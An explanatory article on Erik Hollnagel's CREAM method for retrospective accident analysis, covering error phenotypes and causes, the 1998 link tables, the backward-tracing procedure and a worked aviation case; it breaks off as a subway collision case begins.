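# Retrospective CREAM: classifying errors and their causes in accident analysis, and its possible use for AI agent failures

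## Why Hollnagel separated visible errors from their causes

The Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) is used to study how human actions contribute to failures in technical systems such as aircraft, ships and power stations. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel published it in 1998. Analysts can use it to estimate how likely people are to fail at a future task, or to work back from an accident to its causes. The second use, called retrospective CREAM, rests on an idea from Hollnagel's 1993 paper "The phenotype of erroneous actions". He argued that a classification goes wrong when it uses the same category for what an erroneous action looked like and what caused it.

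Hollnagel worked in human reliability analysis, the branch of risk assessment that estimates how often people will fail at the actions a system depends on. Engineers who assess a nuclear plant have failure rates for pumps and valves, and they want comparable figures for operators. Massaiu (2006) points out in *Human error and models of behaviour* that a definition of error for this purpose will focus on what operators might do and what would follow. Accident investigators, by contrast, mostly want to know why the action occurred.

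### What an investigation has to explain

Under the rules of the United Nations' aviation agency (ICAO, 2015), the sole objective of an accident investigation is prevention, not blame or liability. Investigators should identify both the immediate causes and the underlying systemic ones. Their final report has to move from facts through analysis to conclusions and safety recommendations, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, a summary by IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. A useful finding therefore identifies something people can change.

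"Human error" does badly by that standard, although investigators and journalists use it constantly. Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021), in *State of science*, found that safety-critical industries commonly attribute between 50% and 90% of accidents to human failure. Massaiu cites a review by Hollnagel of surveys from 1960 to 1990 that put the share anywhere from about 20% to about 80%. The estimates vary because the people making them did not agree on what to count as human error. Massaiu argues that thirty years of changing technology cannot explain so wide a gap, and the estimates still differ when they cover only front-line operators in a single industry.

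Even an accurate error label can be useless. In the Second World War, the American B-17 bomber had unusually many crash landings. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis, whose work Read and colleagues describe, noticed that the switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and next to each other. Busy pilots were retracting the wheels when they meant to retract the flaps. Chapanis put a small rubber wheel on one control and a wedge on the other, and these errors almost disappeared. "Pilot error" would have correctly described every one of those crashes, but nobody could have worked out the fix from that label.

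Woods and Cook write in *Perspectives on Human Error* that investigations often stop too early because the search for causes tends to end at the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently. There is nearly always such a person. Knowing the outcome makes this worse. They cite an experiment in which anaesthesiologists consistently rated care as substandard when told the outcome was bad, but found identical care acceptable when the outcome was neutral. Woods and Cook conclude that the label "human error" should start an investigation rather than end it.

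Blaming the organisation instead of the operator does not help much either. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) begins with a parable about an operator who enters the wrong number and blows up a machine. Enlightened observers shift the blame to the managers and designers. The managers reply that they had deadlines and budgets and ask what they should do differently next time, and the observers hesitate. "Organisational failure" explains no more than "operator error" if nobody can say how the organisation's decisions led the operator to enter the wrong number. Investigators now routinely look for organisational failures. According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Army identifies systemic failures behind D.C. midair collision* (2026), the US Army's report on the 2025 collision between an airliner and one of its helicopters over Washington found many systemic breakdowns.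 But a list of breakdowns does not show how each one affected what the people involved did.

### The basic terms

Suppose a man has to take a heart pill at eight in the morning but takes it at eleven, and his clinic records a "medication error". This is a flat label, meaning a category attached to an incident with no stated link to any other category. The error mode is the observable form of the action, here "too late". A cause is a factor in the person, the technology or the organisation that helped bring about the error mode. In this example, the man might have forgotten the pill because the telephone rang as he was going to the cupboard.

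CREAM divides such a chain into pairs, each made up of an effect, called the consequent, and a possible cause of it, called the antecedent. The late pill is a consequent, and forgetting is its antecedent. One step further back, forgetting is the consequent, and the telephone call is its antecedent.

Another patient might take the same pill three hours late because the box had no time written on it, or because the pharmacy was shut. The error mode is the same in all these cases, but an alarm clock would help only the man who forgot.

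### The complaint of 1993

Hollnagel criticized the taxonomies of his day for mixing manifestations with causes, and he attributed this to their reliance on subjective evidence. Someone asked about a slip will say something like "I was distracted and pressed the wrong key". That answer combines the cause (distraction) with the manifestation (pressing the wrong key), but a bystander could have confirmed only the manifestation.

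The two most influential general schemes are Hollnagel's and James Reason's Generic Error Modelling System (1990). Reason's shows the difficulty, because it sorts errors by what went on in the mind. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) summarises his account of slips, which are errors people make while doing a task they know how to do. One slip, perceptual confusion, is performing the correct action on the wrong target because the two targets look alike. Other slips, called omission, repetition and reversal, come from a badly timed check on one's own progress. An analyst can see a reversal in a recording, but can only guess that someone acted on the wrong target because it looked like the right one.

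Human reliability analysts had a simpler scheme. Alan Swain divided errors into omissions, where someone fails to perform a required action, and commissions, where someone performs an incorrect or unnecessary one (*A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, 2025). These categories are much closer to what an observer can see, but they are very coarse because almost anything can be a commission.

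Accounts of accidents still commonly mix visible errors with their possible causes. Firehouse's *Human Error, Oversight Failures Factors in Deadly PA Medical Jet Crash* (2026) lists both fatigued pilots and an improper setting on the jet's tail among the issues in the 2025 crash of a Learjet in Philadelphia. The tail setting is a manifestation, while fatigue is a condition that might help explain it, though someone would have to show that it did.

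Hollnagel borrowed two terms from biology, where an organism's phenotype is its observable traits and its genotype is its genetic make-up. He called the visible form of an erroneous action its phenotype and the causes its genotype. The analogy fits in one respect: different genotypes can produce the same phenotype, so examining an error's visible form more closely will not reveal its causes. It is otherwise rather loose, since a laboratory can sequence a genotype directly, but an investigator usually has to infer a lapse of attention from circumstances and testimony. Biologists also separate the environment from the genes, while CREAM counts a badly placed switch or a gap in training as part of the genotype.

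### The phenotypes, applied to three keystrokes

A phenotype is a departure from a plan, so the observer needs to know the correct sequence of actions beforehand. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) gives an example for a radiation therapy machine modelled loosely on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. To give a shallow electron-beam treatment, the operator presses E to select the beam, presses Enter to confirm the data on the screen, waits until the beam is ready and presses B to fire.

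Bolton reprints Hollnagel's list, which starts with nine simple, or "zero-order", phenotypes. An observer can detect each one from a single action in the plan. The right-hand column below applies them to the sequence E, Enter, B.

| Zero-order phenotype | What the observer sees | On the radiation machine |
|---|---|---|
| Premature start | An action starts too early | B before the beam is ready |
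| Delayed start | An action starts too late | B long after the beam is ready |
| Premature finish | An action ends too soon | E released before the press registers |
| Delayed completion | An action ends too late | Enter held down too long |
| Omission | An action does not occur | The session ends without Enter |
| Jump forward | An action that belongs later occurs now | B straight after E |
| Jump backward | An earlier action occurs again | E, Enter, E |
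| Repetition | The last action occurs again | E, Enter, Enter |
| Intrusion | An unplanned action occurs | X, the key for x-ray treatment |

Complex or "first-order" phenotypes are combinations of these. Take an operator who presses E, then B, then Enter. After E nothing is wrong. When B comes, the observer can record a jump forward and may suspect that Enter has gone missing. Then the operator presses Enter, and there is no omission after all. A skip ahead followed by a jump back amounts to a reversal, in which two neighbouring actions change places. (The table defines a jump backward as performing an action one has already performed, and this operator had not yet pressed Enter. "Backward" must here mean backward in the plan.)

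The other first-order phenotypes work in the same way. Several intrusions in a row make a spurious intrusion, or a capture if they belong to another action sequence. Losing one's place means skipping and jumping until the order is arbitrary, and recovering means going back for missed actions. Side tracking replaces one part of the plan with another, and several premature starts or finishes together make a time compression. Another phenotype is skipping over several actions in either direction. Hollnagel allowed for second-order phenotypes, built from first-order ones, but did not describe any, as Bolton notes.

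The exact list varies between sources. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (2020) credits Hollnagel with eight simple phenotypes, including reversal and replacement. The nine in the table cover only timing and order, so they can't describe errors such as pushing a lever too hard or in the wrong direction. Hollnagel closed this gap in 1998 with his eight error modes. Researchers who annotate videos of people following procedures have recently arrived at a very similar classification in a different way. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026) treats mistakes as edits to a sequence of steps (deletion, insertion, substitution, transposition) and adds "wrong execution" for the right step done with the wrong local details.

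### Precision against meaning

Phenotypes can be useful without a theory of the mind behind them. Bolton and colleagues used a model checker, a program that searches every state a modelled system can reach, to test whether a radiation machine could ever fire its beam at x-ray power while the spreader, the part that spreads and weakens an x-ray beam, was out of place. X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment, so firing without the spreader in place could kill a patient. With an operator who made no errors, the program searched 1,648 states and found the machine safe. When they allowed a single erroneous act of any kind (omission, jump, repetition or intrusion), it found a way to the lethal state in 44 seconds.

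In the modelled machine, a single intrusion can lead to the beam firing at x-ray power with the spreader out of the way. An operator who wants the electron beam presses X by mistake, notices, goes back and presses E. The spreader moves out of the way, but the power takes a while to drop from the x-ray level, and an operator who confirms and fires quickly does so before it drops. Bolton and colleagues devised a design change that prevents this, and they didn't need to know why an operator would press X. They had to leave out the four timing phenotypes because their method could not represent time.

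An investigator of a real accident like this would also want to know why the operator pressed X. The operator may have misread the prescription, confused two patients, or pressed X from habit after giving x-ray treatments all morning. "Intrusion" fits all three explanations, so it doesn't help the investigator choose between them. Hollnagel ended the 1993 paper on this difficulty, which he described as a trade-off between precision and meaningfulness. Two people with the same keystroke log and the same plan ought to agree that X was an intrusion, but they learn very little from that label. "Capture" is more informative because it suggests that some other routine took over. But to use it, the observer has to wait for several actions and recognise the routine they came from, and is more likely to be wrong.

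Even a simple phenotype sometimes can't be identified right away. An hour after the man should have taken his heart pill, nobody can tell whether he is late or has left it out. *HelpMeOut* (2026), a benchmark of errors in household tasks, has the same problem. People can do the parts of a chore in different orders, so the annotators confirm an omission only when the task ends. If the missing step becomes apparent earlier, for instance because someone puts an item away before doing what the task requires with it, they label the error "anticipation" rather than an omission. The same missing step can therefore fall into either category, depending on whether it becomes apparent before the task ends.

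Massaiu has a more basic objection, which is that manifestations are not plain observations. Saying that an operator wrongly opened a valve, rather than just that the operator opened it, requires comparing the action with a standard, in this case that the valve should have stayed closed. Without an agreed standard, every commission is also an omission of something. Massaiu grants that this makes no practical difference when the standard is obvious, as it is on the radiation machine. The objection matters when the written procedure and the normal way of working have come to differ, because two analysts can then agree on every entry in the log and still disagree about whether an error occurred. Later critics went further and doubted the idea of error itself.

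Massaiu's objection seems right, but it weakens Hollnagel's distinction less than one might expect. Analysts who disagree about a phenotype can look for the source of their disagreement by comparing the log with the plan. When they disagree about a cause, they also need a theory of how people behave, as Massaiu says. He also accepts that a scheme is better when it separates causes from manifestations and explains how they are related.

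An accident investigator needs to work back from the visible error to its cause, which is difficult. According to Bolton, engineers have used phenotypes, the visible forms of errors, mostly to detect errors as they happen and to generate them in models, while designers have used Reason's scheme to understand what causes errors. Bolton says Hollnagel's 1998 scheme uses both classifications without accounting for the connection between them. This is a severe criticism of a method that relies mainly on tables linking effects to possible causes, and whether it is fair depends on what those links contain.

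## The 1998 tables of error modes, causes and links

Bolton's criticism is about the connection between visible errors and their causes. CREAM makes this connection through a set of printed tables. Hollnagel's *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)* (1998) combined individual, technological and organisational factors in a single classification, with eight error modes and 14 groups of causes. For each effect, a link table lists the antecedents an analyst may choose from.

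### The eight error modes

Suppose a plant worker has to wait until a tank is full, hold down a pump's start button for five seconds, turn a valve wheel slowly to the left until the valve is half open, and then switch on a heater. The worker could go wrong in any of the eight ways.

| Error mode | Specific forms | In the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Too early, too late, omitted | Presses the button before the tank is full |
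| Duration | Too long, too short | Lets go of the button after two seconds |
| Force | Too much, too little | Pushes the wheel too weakly to move it |
| Distance | Too far, too short | Opens the valve all the way |
| Speed | Too fast, too slow | Spins the wheel, so the pressure surges |
| Direction | Wrong direction, wrong type of movement | Turns the wheel to the right |
| Object | Nearby, similar or unrelated object | Turns the wheel of the next valve along |
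| Sequence | Omission, skip forward, skip backward, repetition, reversal, wrong action | Switches on the heater before opening the valve |

Hollnagel gathered the modes into four broader groups. Timing and duration make up "action at the wrong time", while force, distance, speed and direction make up "action of the wrong type". "Action at the wrong object" and "action in the wrong place" contain one mode each, object and sequence. ("Place" here means a place in the sequence, not a location.)

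The specific forms vary a little between accounts. *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, lists commission and intrusion under sequence instead of the omission and skipping in the table above. It also lists "wrong action" under object.

A more serious difficulty is that omission appears under both timing and sequence. In 2008 a heat exchanger burst at a tyre and rubber factory in Houston and released ammonia, killing one worker. During maintenance the day before, someone had closed a valve between the exchanger and its pressure relief valve, and nobody had reopened it. Moura (2014), in *Human error analysis*, classified the failure to reopen the valve as a sequence error, a jump forward. An analyst could also classify it as an omission under timing, because the valve was never reopened. Analysts who agree on the facts can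 therefore choose different error modes, so a count of error modes across many accidents will depend on which mode the analysts habitually choose in such cases.

Timing, distance and speed also overlap because each depends physically on the other two. Hollnagel discussed a 1995 New York subway accident in which a train passed a red signal and hit the train ahead, killing its own driver and injuring 54 passengers. An automatic brake should have stopped it. An analyst could classify the error as "too fast" or "too far". Hollnagel preferred "too far", arguing that the collision happened because the train covered the whole distance between the signal and the train ahead. This is reasonable, but a slower train might have stopped in time, so the facts are consistent with either classification.

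### The 14 groups of causes

The causes fall into three categories: person, technology and organisation. The table gives the main entries in each category. These entries serve as causes of the error modes, but Hollnagel called them general consequents because each may itself be the effect of an earlier cause.

| Category | Group | General consequents |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Observation | Observation missed, false observation, wrong identification |
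| Person | Interpretation | Faulty diagnosis, wrong reasoning, decision error, delayed interpretation, incorrect prediction |
| Person | Planning | Inadequate plan, priority error |
| Person | Temporary factors | Memory failure, fear, distraction, fatigue, performance variability, inattention, physiological stress, psychological stress |
| Person | Permanent factors | Functional impairment, cognitive style, cognitive bias |
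| Technology | Equipment failure | Equipment failure, software fault |
| Technology | Procedures | Inadequate procedure |
| Technology | Temporary interface problems | Access limitations, ambiguous information, incomplete information |
| Technology | Permanent interface problems | Access problems, mislabelling |
| Organisation | Communication | Communication failure, missing information |
| Organisation | Organisation | Maintenance failure, inadequate quality control, management problem, design failure, inadequate task allocation, social pressure |
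| Organisation | Training | Insufficient skills, insufficient knowledge |
| Organisation | Ambient conditions | Temperature, sound, humidity, illumination, other, adverse ambient conditions |
| Organisation | Working conditions | Excessive demand, inadequate workplace layout, inadequate team support, irregular working hours |

These 49 general consequents divide further into specific ones. Under "faulty diagnosis", for instance, an analyst can record that a diagnosis was wrong or only incomplete. The 1998 tables have about 120 specific entries, including the specific forms of the error modes.

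In these tables, functional impairment covers lasting disabilities such as deafness or colour blindness. Cognitive style is the way a person habitually looks for information, such as checking things one at a time or several at once. Cognitive bias includes looking only for evidence that confirms what one already believes. Performance variability means a person's actions are less precise than usual.

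Whether a factor is temporary or permanent affects the remedy. Rest will help a tired operator, but a colour-blind operator needs a display that doesn't rely on colour. The same distinction applies to the interface groups. Someone can move a clipboard that is covering a gauge, but if the designer put the gauge where the operator can't see it, the problem will come back on every shift.

Hollnagel puts procedures under technology, apparently because a written procedure is something an operator works with, like a control panel. He puts design failure under organisation, even though a badly designed panel is a piece of technology. An investigator can therefore record both that a label was wrong and that a design failure caused it. This is useful in cases like the B-17 crashes, where the pilots' error mode was "wrong object" and the problem Chapanis found and fixed can be classed as "design failure".

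Moura chose this classification for a collection of accidents from many industries because it clearly separates erroneous actions from their possible causes. The terms are also general enough to fit most industrial sectors.

### Why execution is not among the causes

Hollnagel distinguished four cognitive functions: observation, interpretation, planning and execution. The first three each have a group of causes. Execution does not, because a failure of execution is itself an observable erroneous action, such as turning the wrong wheel or turning the right one too far, and the error modes already describe such actions.

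A causal group for execution would bring back the confusion Hollnagel complained of in 1993. An investigator could write that the worker turned the wrong wheel because of an execution failure, which only describes the same event twice. Moura lists execution under the heading "man", but the entries are the four groups of error modes (wrong time, type, object and place).

Sometimes a person sees the situation correctly, understands it, forms a good plan and then makes a mistake in carrying it out. The scheme can classify such errors, but the analyst has to look for a condition that made the mistake more likely. This might be a temporary factor, such as distraction or performance variability, or a misleading label on the control.

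### The two tables for observation

Each group of causes has two tables. An analyst uses one to classify what happened and the other to look for what caused it. The classification table for observation follows.

| General consequent | Specific consequent | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Observation missed | Overlook cue or signal | The person misses a signal or event that should have started an action |
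| Observation missed | Overlook measurement | The person misses some information, usually during a sequence of actions |
| False observation | False reaction | The person responds to the wrong stimulus |
| False observation | False recognition | The person takes some event or information for something else |
| Wrong identification | Mistaken cue | The person takes a signal or cue for something else |
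| Wrong identification | Partial identification | The person identifies an event or some information incompletely |
| Wrong identification | Incorrect identification | The person identifies an event or some information incorrectly |

The categories are not as distinct as they might be. "False recognition" and "mistaken cue" both involve taking one thing for another, and the definitions separate them only by whether the thing was an event or a cue. An analyst reading a short accident report may have no way to tell. The choice has consequences, because false observation and wrong identification have different rows in the link table:

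| General consequent | General antecedents | Specific antecedents |
|---|---|---|
| Observation missed | Equipment failure, faulty diagnosis, inadequate plan, functional impairment, inattention | Information overload, noise, multiple signals, parallax |
| False observation | Fatigue, distraction | None defined |
| Wrong identification | Distraction, missing information, faulty diagnosis, mislabelling | Ambiguous symbol set, ambiguous signals, erroneous information, habit or expectancy, information overload |

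A general antecedent is a category that has its own row in another link table, where the analyst can look up its possible causes. The five general antecedents of a missed observation lead to five groups: equipment failure, interpretation, planning, permanent personal factors and temporary personal factors. An analyst who chooses "inattention" goes next to the table for temporary personal factors to look for what might have caused it.

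A specific antecedent is a concrete cause at which the branch ends. One example is parallax, the misreading that occurs when someone looks at a needle on a dial from an angle. Once the investigator has established that this happened, the table for observation lists no earlier cause. In the heart pill example from the previous section, if the man interrupted his trip to the cupboard to take a call, CREAM would classify this as a distraction, and "telephone" is one of the specific antecedents of distraction.

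Hollnagel didn't always draw the line between general and specific antecedents in the same place. "Mislabelling" is a general antecedent of wrong identification, so an analyst who chooses it can go on to ask why the label was wrong. In the separate link table for error modes, "incorrect label" is a specific antecedent of acting on the wrong object, so the branch ends when an analyst chooses it. Whether the analysis can continue past a bad label therefore depends on whether the analyst thinks the person misread the label before acting on it.

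### What a link asserts

A consequent's direct antecedents are those in its own row, and its indirect antecedents are those in other rows of the same table. For example, a ship's officer might miss a warning light at the end of a double watch, and fatigue seems the likely cause. The row for "observation missed" doesn't include fatigue, but the next row, for "false observation", does. Fatigue is therefore an indirect antecedent of "observation missed", and the analyst may still consider it.

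The distinction between direct and indirect antecedents helps an analyst decide what to look at first, since direct antecedents are more closely related to the consequent. The tables also allow more links than they appear to. Including indirect antecedents raises the number of possible general antecedents from five to nine for a missed observation, and from two to nine for a false observation. All three kinds of observation failure then share the same list, and the rows affect only the order in which the analyst goes through it.

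Indirect antecedents also offered a simpler way to link correct actions to other categories. People do many things correctly before an accident, and Hollnagel suggested a category called "no erroneous action" for these. A correct action can come before or after practically anything, so linking it directly would mean adding it to every row in every table and listing every other category in its own row. If each table instead has a single row for correct actions, they become an indirect antecedent of everything else in that table.

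The simpler solution is to leave correct actions out. But if only errors and failures remain, each link looks like a claim that one thing caused another. Hollnagel meant the slightly weaker claim that the antecedent might have led to the consequent, and the investigator has to find out whether it did in each case.

This partly answers Bolton, since the 1998 scheme does connect visible errors to causes, and the connections are specific enough to disagree with. For example, fatigue isn't listed as a direct antecedent of a missed observation, and it is hard to see why. But Bolton is right if accounting for a connection means explaining it, because the tables don't explain how an antecedent produces its consequent, how often it does so, or under what conditions. They list "faulty diagnosis" as a direct antecedent of "observation missed", and the reader has to work out the mechanism. Perhaps operators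 who have decided that the leak is in one pipe stop looking at the gauge on the other.

Ljung Aust, Habibovic and colleagues (2012), who later adapted the method for road accidents, call their version "not a provider but an organiser of explanations" in *Manual for DREAM version 3.2*, and say the same of all other methods of accident analysis. An analyst may use a category only when evidence from the accident supports it.

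### A network instead of a tree

Arranging the 14 groups as a tree, with person, technology and organisation as the main branches, only helps the reader find a category. The links themselves do not form a tree, because one antecedent can lead to several consequents. "Faulty diagnosis" is an antecedent of both "observation missed" and "wrong identification", and "distraction" of both "false observation" and "wrong identification". The links also connect different branches, as when an equipment failure leads to a missed observation, so an investigator can move from the person to the technology in one step and come back to the person later.

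This arrangement follows from Hollnagel's view of how people think. Psychologists often described the mind as processing information in stages, in which a person perceives a signal, works out what it means, decides what to do and then acts. In the simplest version, an error at one stage can affect only later stages, so a missed signal can lead to a wrong diagnosis but not the other way round. A classification built on this model could list the stages in order and have the analyst work back through them one at a time.

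CREAM rests on Hollnagel's contextual control model. He described human performance as "the controlled use of competence adapted to the requirements of the situation". Competence is what a person can do. It consists of cognitive functions, skills and knowledge, and practice has turned some of the skills and knowledge into ready-made routines. Control is how the person chooses among these, and it varies in degree.

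There are four modes of control. In scrambled control, as in a panic, a person chooses the next action almost at random. In opportunistic control, the person reacts to whatever stands out at the moment. In tactical control, the person follows a known procedure or plan, and in strategic control, the person also considers longer-term goals. Hollnagel held that people perform more reliably as their control increases.

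On this view, people do not observe, interpret, plan and act in a fixed order. An experienced operator may begin with a plan and look only at the instruments that bear on it. Someone under pressure may act first and work out the situation from the result. If the order can vary, a failure in any of these functions could precede a failure in another, so the tables need links in both directions. A faulty diagnosis, which comes late in the model of stages, can therefore appear in CREAM as the cause of a missed observation.

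The model of control justifies having a network but doesn't determine its links. For example, it doesn't imply that "inadequate plan" belongs in the row for missed observations or that "missing information" belongs in the row for wrong identifications. Hollnagel had to choose the links using his knowledge of psychology and industrial accidents, and another expert might have chosen somewhat different ones.

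A network is also awkward to use on paper. Hollnagel wrote in *CREAM*, an online introduction from about 2002, that keeping track of an analysis had been a practical problem from the beginning. The method was recursive (each step repeats the same operation on the result of the last) and the classification was non-hierarchical, so analysts had to jump from table to table and remember which branches they had not finished. He and others made hypertext versions, and Esa Rantanen and Roger Serwy at the University of Illinois later wrote a program, the CREAM Navigator. *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)*, the SKYbrary summary, still warns that the method looks complicated and daunting to a novice.

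### Comparison with sorting by level

A simpler scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, appeared at about the same time. Shappell and Weigmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, wanted a general framework because most accident reporting systems were not based on a theory of human error, so the resulting databases made it laborious to find out what might prevent such errors. Their system draws on Reason's distinction between active failures, which are the unsafe acts themselves, and latent failures, which lie dormant in the organisation. Its four levels are unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences (*HFACS Reading Assignement*, a training text).

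Suppose a pilot misses a radio instruction because of tiredness, after a supervisor scheduled too little rest between flights. An analyst using the four levels would enter the missed instruction as an unsafe act, the tiredness as a precondition and the schedule as unsafe supervision. The analyst could make the same three entries if the pilot had been tired because of a sick child at home, although the order of the levels suggests that the schedule contributed to the tiredness and the tiredness to the missed instruction. With CREAM, the analyst would have to trace the missed observation to fatigue, and fatigue to one of the antecedents in its row, with evidence for each step.

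Unlike CREAM, the four levels help the analyst remember to look beyond the cockpit, because an analyst who leaves the supervision level blank can see the gap. In CREAM, a branch may legitimately go from an error mode to a missed observation and end at "information overload", even though nobody has asked why there was so much information.

The lowest level also mixes causes with manifestations, since its unsafe acts include "decision errors" and "perceptual errors". Moura objected that categories such as crew resource management (the airlines' term for how a crew works together) tie the system closely to aviation. An analyst of refinery fires would have had to change them.

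### The gaps Hollnagel acknowledged

Hollnagel acknowledged weaknesses in the tables, including that they contain relatively few specific antecedents. "False observation" has none, and the shortage is worst in the parts of the scheme furthest from the operator. None of the six general consequents in the organisation group or the two in the training group has a specific antecedent. An investigator who reaches "management problem" therefore has no list of concrete things a manager might have done, which is the same difficulty the managers had in the parable about the exploding machine.

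Some general consequents have no antecedents of either kind. This makes sense for certain ambient conditions, such as humidity, because investigators have little reason to ask what caused them. For others, such as cognitive bias, Hollnagel did not supply any. An investigator who concludes that a crew kept looking for evidence of a fault they had already settled on will find no possible causes of that bias in the tables.

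Hollnagel also acknowledged a bias towards the process industries, especially nuclear power, where he had done much of the underlying research. Several of the specific antecedents for observation (multiple signals, an ambiguous symbol set, parallax) are problems for someone reading an instrument panel and are less useful for explaining why a driver failed to see a cyclist.

Hollnagel expected anyone who took the method into a new field to add specific antecedents from that field, and people who adapted it for flying and driving did so. But every new link gives the analyst another alternative to consider, and the alternatives multiply with each step back from the error. Tables that covered every industry might therefore be too large to search.

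## Tracing an accident backwards, with two worked cases

The link tables list the causes an analyst may consider for each kind of error. To find out which applied in a particular accident, the analyst works backwards from the error, one link at a time. *State Misinterpretation in Flight Crew Behaviour* (Baxter, 2000) sets out Hollnagel's procedure for this and applies it to incident reports by airline pilots.

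### Narrowing the search

Before looking for causes, the analyst describes the circumstances using the common performance conditions. Baxter lists eight: the adequacy of the organisation, working conditions, the interface and other support for the operator, the availability of procedures and plans, the number of simultaneous goals, the available time, training and experience, and how well the crew work together. Hollnagel's list also includes the time of day. The analyst takes into account how the conditions affect one another. For example, a crew that works together better has more time for the task.

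Next, the analyst lists only the error modes that could occur in the task. For example, a subway driver can brake too late but cannot steer left. Finally, the analyst compares the conditions with the three categories of causes (person, technology and organisation) to decide where to look first. The analyst might sensibly start with temporary personal factors if the crew had been up all night, or with the interface if they had just been given a new control panel.

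These preparations save work, but they can also bias the result. An investigator who has written "night shift" at the top of the page will probably look for fatigue, and fatigue is common enough on night shifts that they may find it even if it didn't contribute to the accident. Baxter considers the conditions more useful for predicting errors than for explaining them, and left out all three preparations when analysing the pilots' reports. A pilot's report is rarely longer than a few pages, whereas an accident inquiry can produce hundreds of pages about the circumstances. Leaving out the preparations made the search larger, so Baxter wrote software to handle it.

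### The search and its stop rule

The main search begins with an error mode. The analyst decides which specific form it took, looks up its row in the link table and chooses an antecedent. If this is a general antecedent, it becomes the next consequent, and the analyst looks up its row in turn. Baxter summarises the procedure in four steps. Written out so that it covers every branch, it looks like this:

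```
For each error mode in the accident:
    TRACE(error mode)

TRACE(consequent):
    Identify the specific form of the consequent.
    Find every antecedent that the tables allow
        and the evidence supports.
    If there are none, end this branch.
    For each antecedent found:
        Record the link.
        If the antecedent is specific, end this branch.
        If it is general, TRACE(antecedent).
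```

Under the stop rule, a branch ends when the analyst reaches a specific antecedent or can find no further antecedent. The analyst may find none either because the tables list no causes for that consequent or because the investigators have no evidence for any of the causes listed.

Baxter considers it misleading to describe an accident as a chain of events, as people often do, because a chain has only one strand. A driver might miss a signal because of fatigue and also because foliage hid it, and the fatigue and the foliage each have causes of their own. Tracing these causes produces a tree with the error mode at its root and branches that extend into the past. An accident with two error modes has two roots. In the event trees of human reliability analysis, by contrast, each event has exactly two branches, one for success and one for failure.

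A single analysis follows some of the routes through the network of links, and these routes form a tree. If two routes lead to the same cause, that cause appears on the tree twice.

Baxter calls the entries on the tree "attributed causes". The term fits because an analyst chose each one based on the evidence, usually knowing the outcome. The procedure does not test whether removing a cause would have prevented the error.

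### A late descent

Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. In report 326750, a crew flying to Philadelphia was cruising at 29,000 feet when a controller told them to cross a certain point at 25,000 feet. The pilots calculated the distance they needed to descend and then "became preoccupied" with other cockpit duties. They noticed how far they had flown just as the controller asked them to start down. They began the descent but expected to miss the crossing restriction by a mile or two. The controller then gave them a new restriction that allowed a gentler descent.

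Baxter coded this report with a version of CREAM adapted to aviation, in which each table has a two-letter prefix and each entry has a number.

| Look-up | What the pilots reported | Entry chosen | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error modes | The controller had to ask them to start down | Timing, too late | EM1 |
| General antecedents of that error mode | They were preoccupied | Distraction, a temporary personal factor | TP3 |
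| Specific antecedents of distraction | They were busy with cockpit duties | Competing task | TP3.S4 |

The complete code is EM1-TP3-TP3.S4, in which each part goes further back in time than the one before. The last part stands for "competing task", the fourth specific antecedent of distraction. Other entries in that row include a telephone call, a commotion and an interruption by a flight attendant. The branch ends there because "competing task" is a specific antecedent. Baxter found no other antecedents in the report, so the analysis was complete.

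The code doesn't show that the descent was late. In Baxter's scheme, EM1 covers every error of timing or duration, so the same code would describe a crew that started down too early because of a competing task. To tell whether the crew was early or late, a reader needs the written definition that Baxter's program also saved for each entry.

The analyst could also choose how many links to include. The pilots wrote that they had only just noticed their distance from the descent point, which suggests a missed observation. The analyst could therefore use the code EM1-OB1-TP3-TP3.S4, meaning that the distraction led to the missed observation, which made the descent late. Hollnagel's tables list distraction only as an indirect antecedent of a missed observation, but Baxter treated direct and indirect antecedents alike. Both codes fit the report, and the longer one is slightly more informative because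 it suggests that a reminder at the descent point would have helped.

To prevent another late descent, an airline might ask why one pilot wasn't watching the distance while the other dealt with the competing task. The pilots didn't explain this in their account. NASA's analysts can phone a pilot for clarification when a report comes in, but they remove the identifying details before storing it, so a researcher who reads it later can't ask the pilot.

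### How fast the search widens

The search in report 326750 was short because the pilots gave only one explanation. With more evidence, an analyst has more alternatives to consider at each step. "Observation missed", for example, has five general antecedents. If every antecedent also had five, there would be 25 possible chains after two steps back, 125 after three and 625 after four.

Including indirect antecedents raises the count from five to nine. If every row had nine, there would be 729 possible chains after three steps and 6,561 after four. Some rows are much shorter, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why Hollnagel wanted analysts to narrow the search first and why it matters that the evidence rules out most of the alternatives.

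There are only 49 general consequents, so many of these chains must pass through the same categories. A category can even appear twice in one chain. For example, an operator may have missed an observation because of a faulty diagnosis, which may have been caused by an earlier missed observation. This isn't circular, because the two missed observations are separate events. However, the tables contain only categories, so the analyst has to keep track of which event each entry refers to.

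Baxter's program did part of this work by showing only the antecedents that the tables allowed for the current consequent. It also displayed definitions, because the category names were not always easy to tell apart. When an incident contained a link that was missing from the tables, the analyst could add it and continue.

The CREAM Navigator does a similar job for Hollnagel's general tables. Serwy writes in *CREAM Navigator* (2007) that it searches the tables automatically and provides the next step. Serwy considered the method "quite powerful, but cumbersome to do by hand". Later versions of the program let users save their work. A program like this cannot judge whether the evidence supports a link, and it will repeat any mistake in its tables. In December 2011, Serwy corrected an error in the table for one performance condition, four years after releasing that version.

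### The collision on the Williamsburg Bridge

The 1995 New York subway accident that Hollnagel analysed is a harder case because it involved several people and a safety system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 1996.

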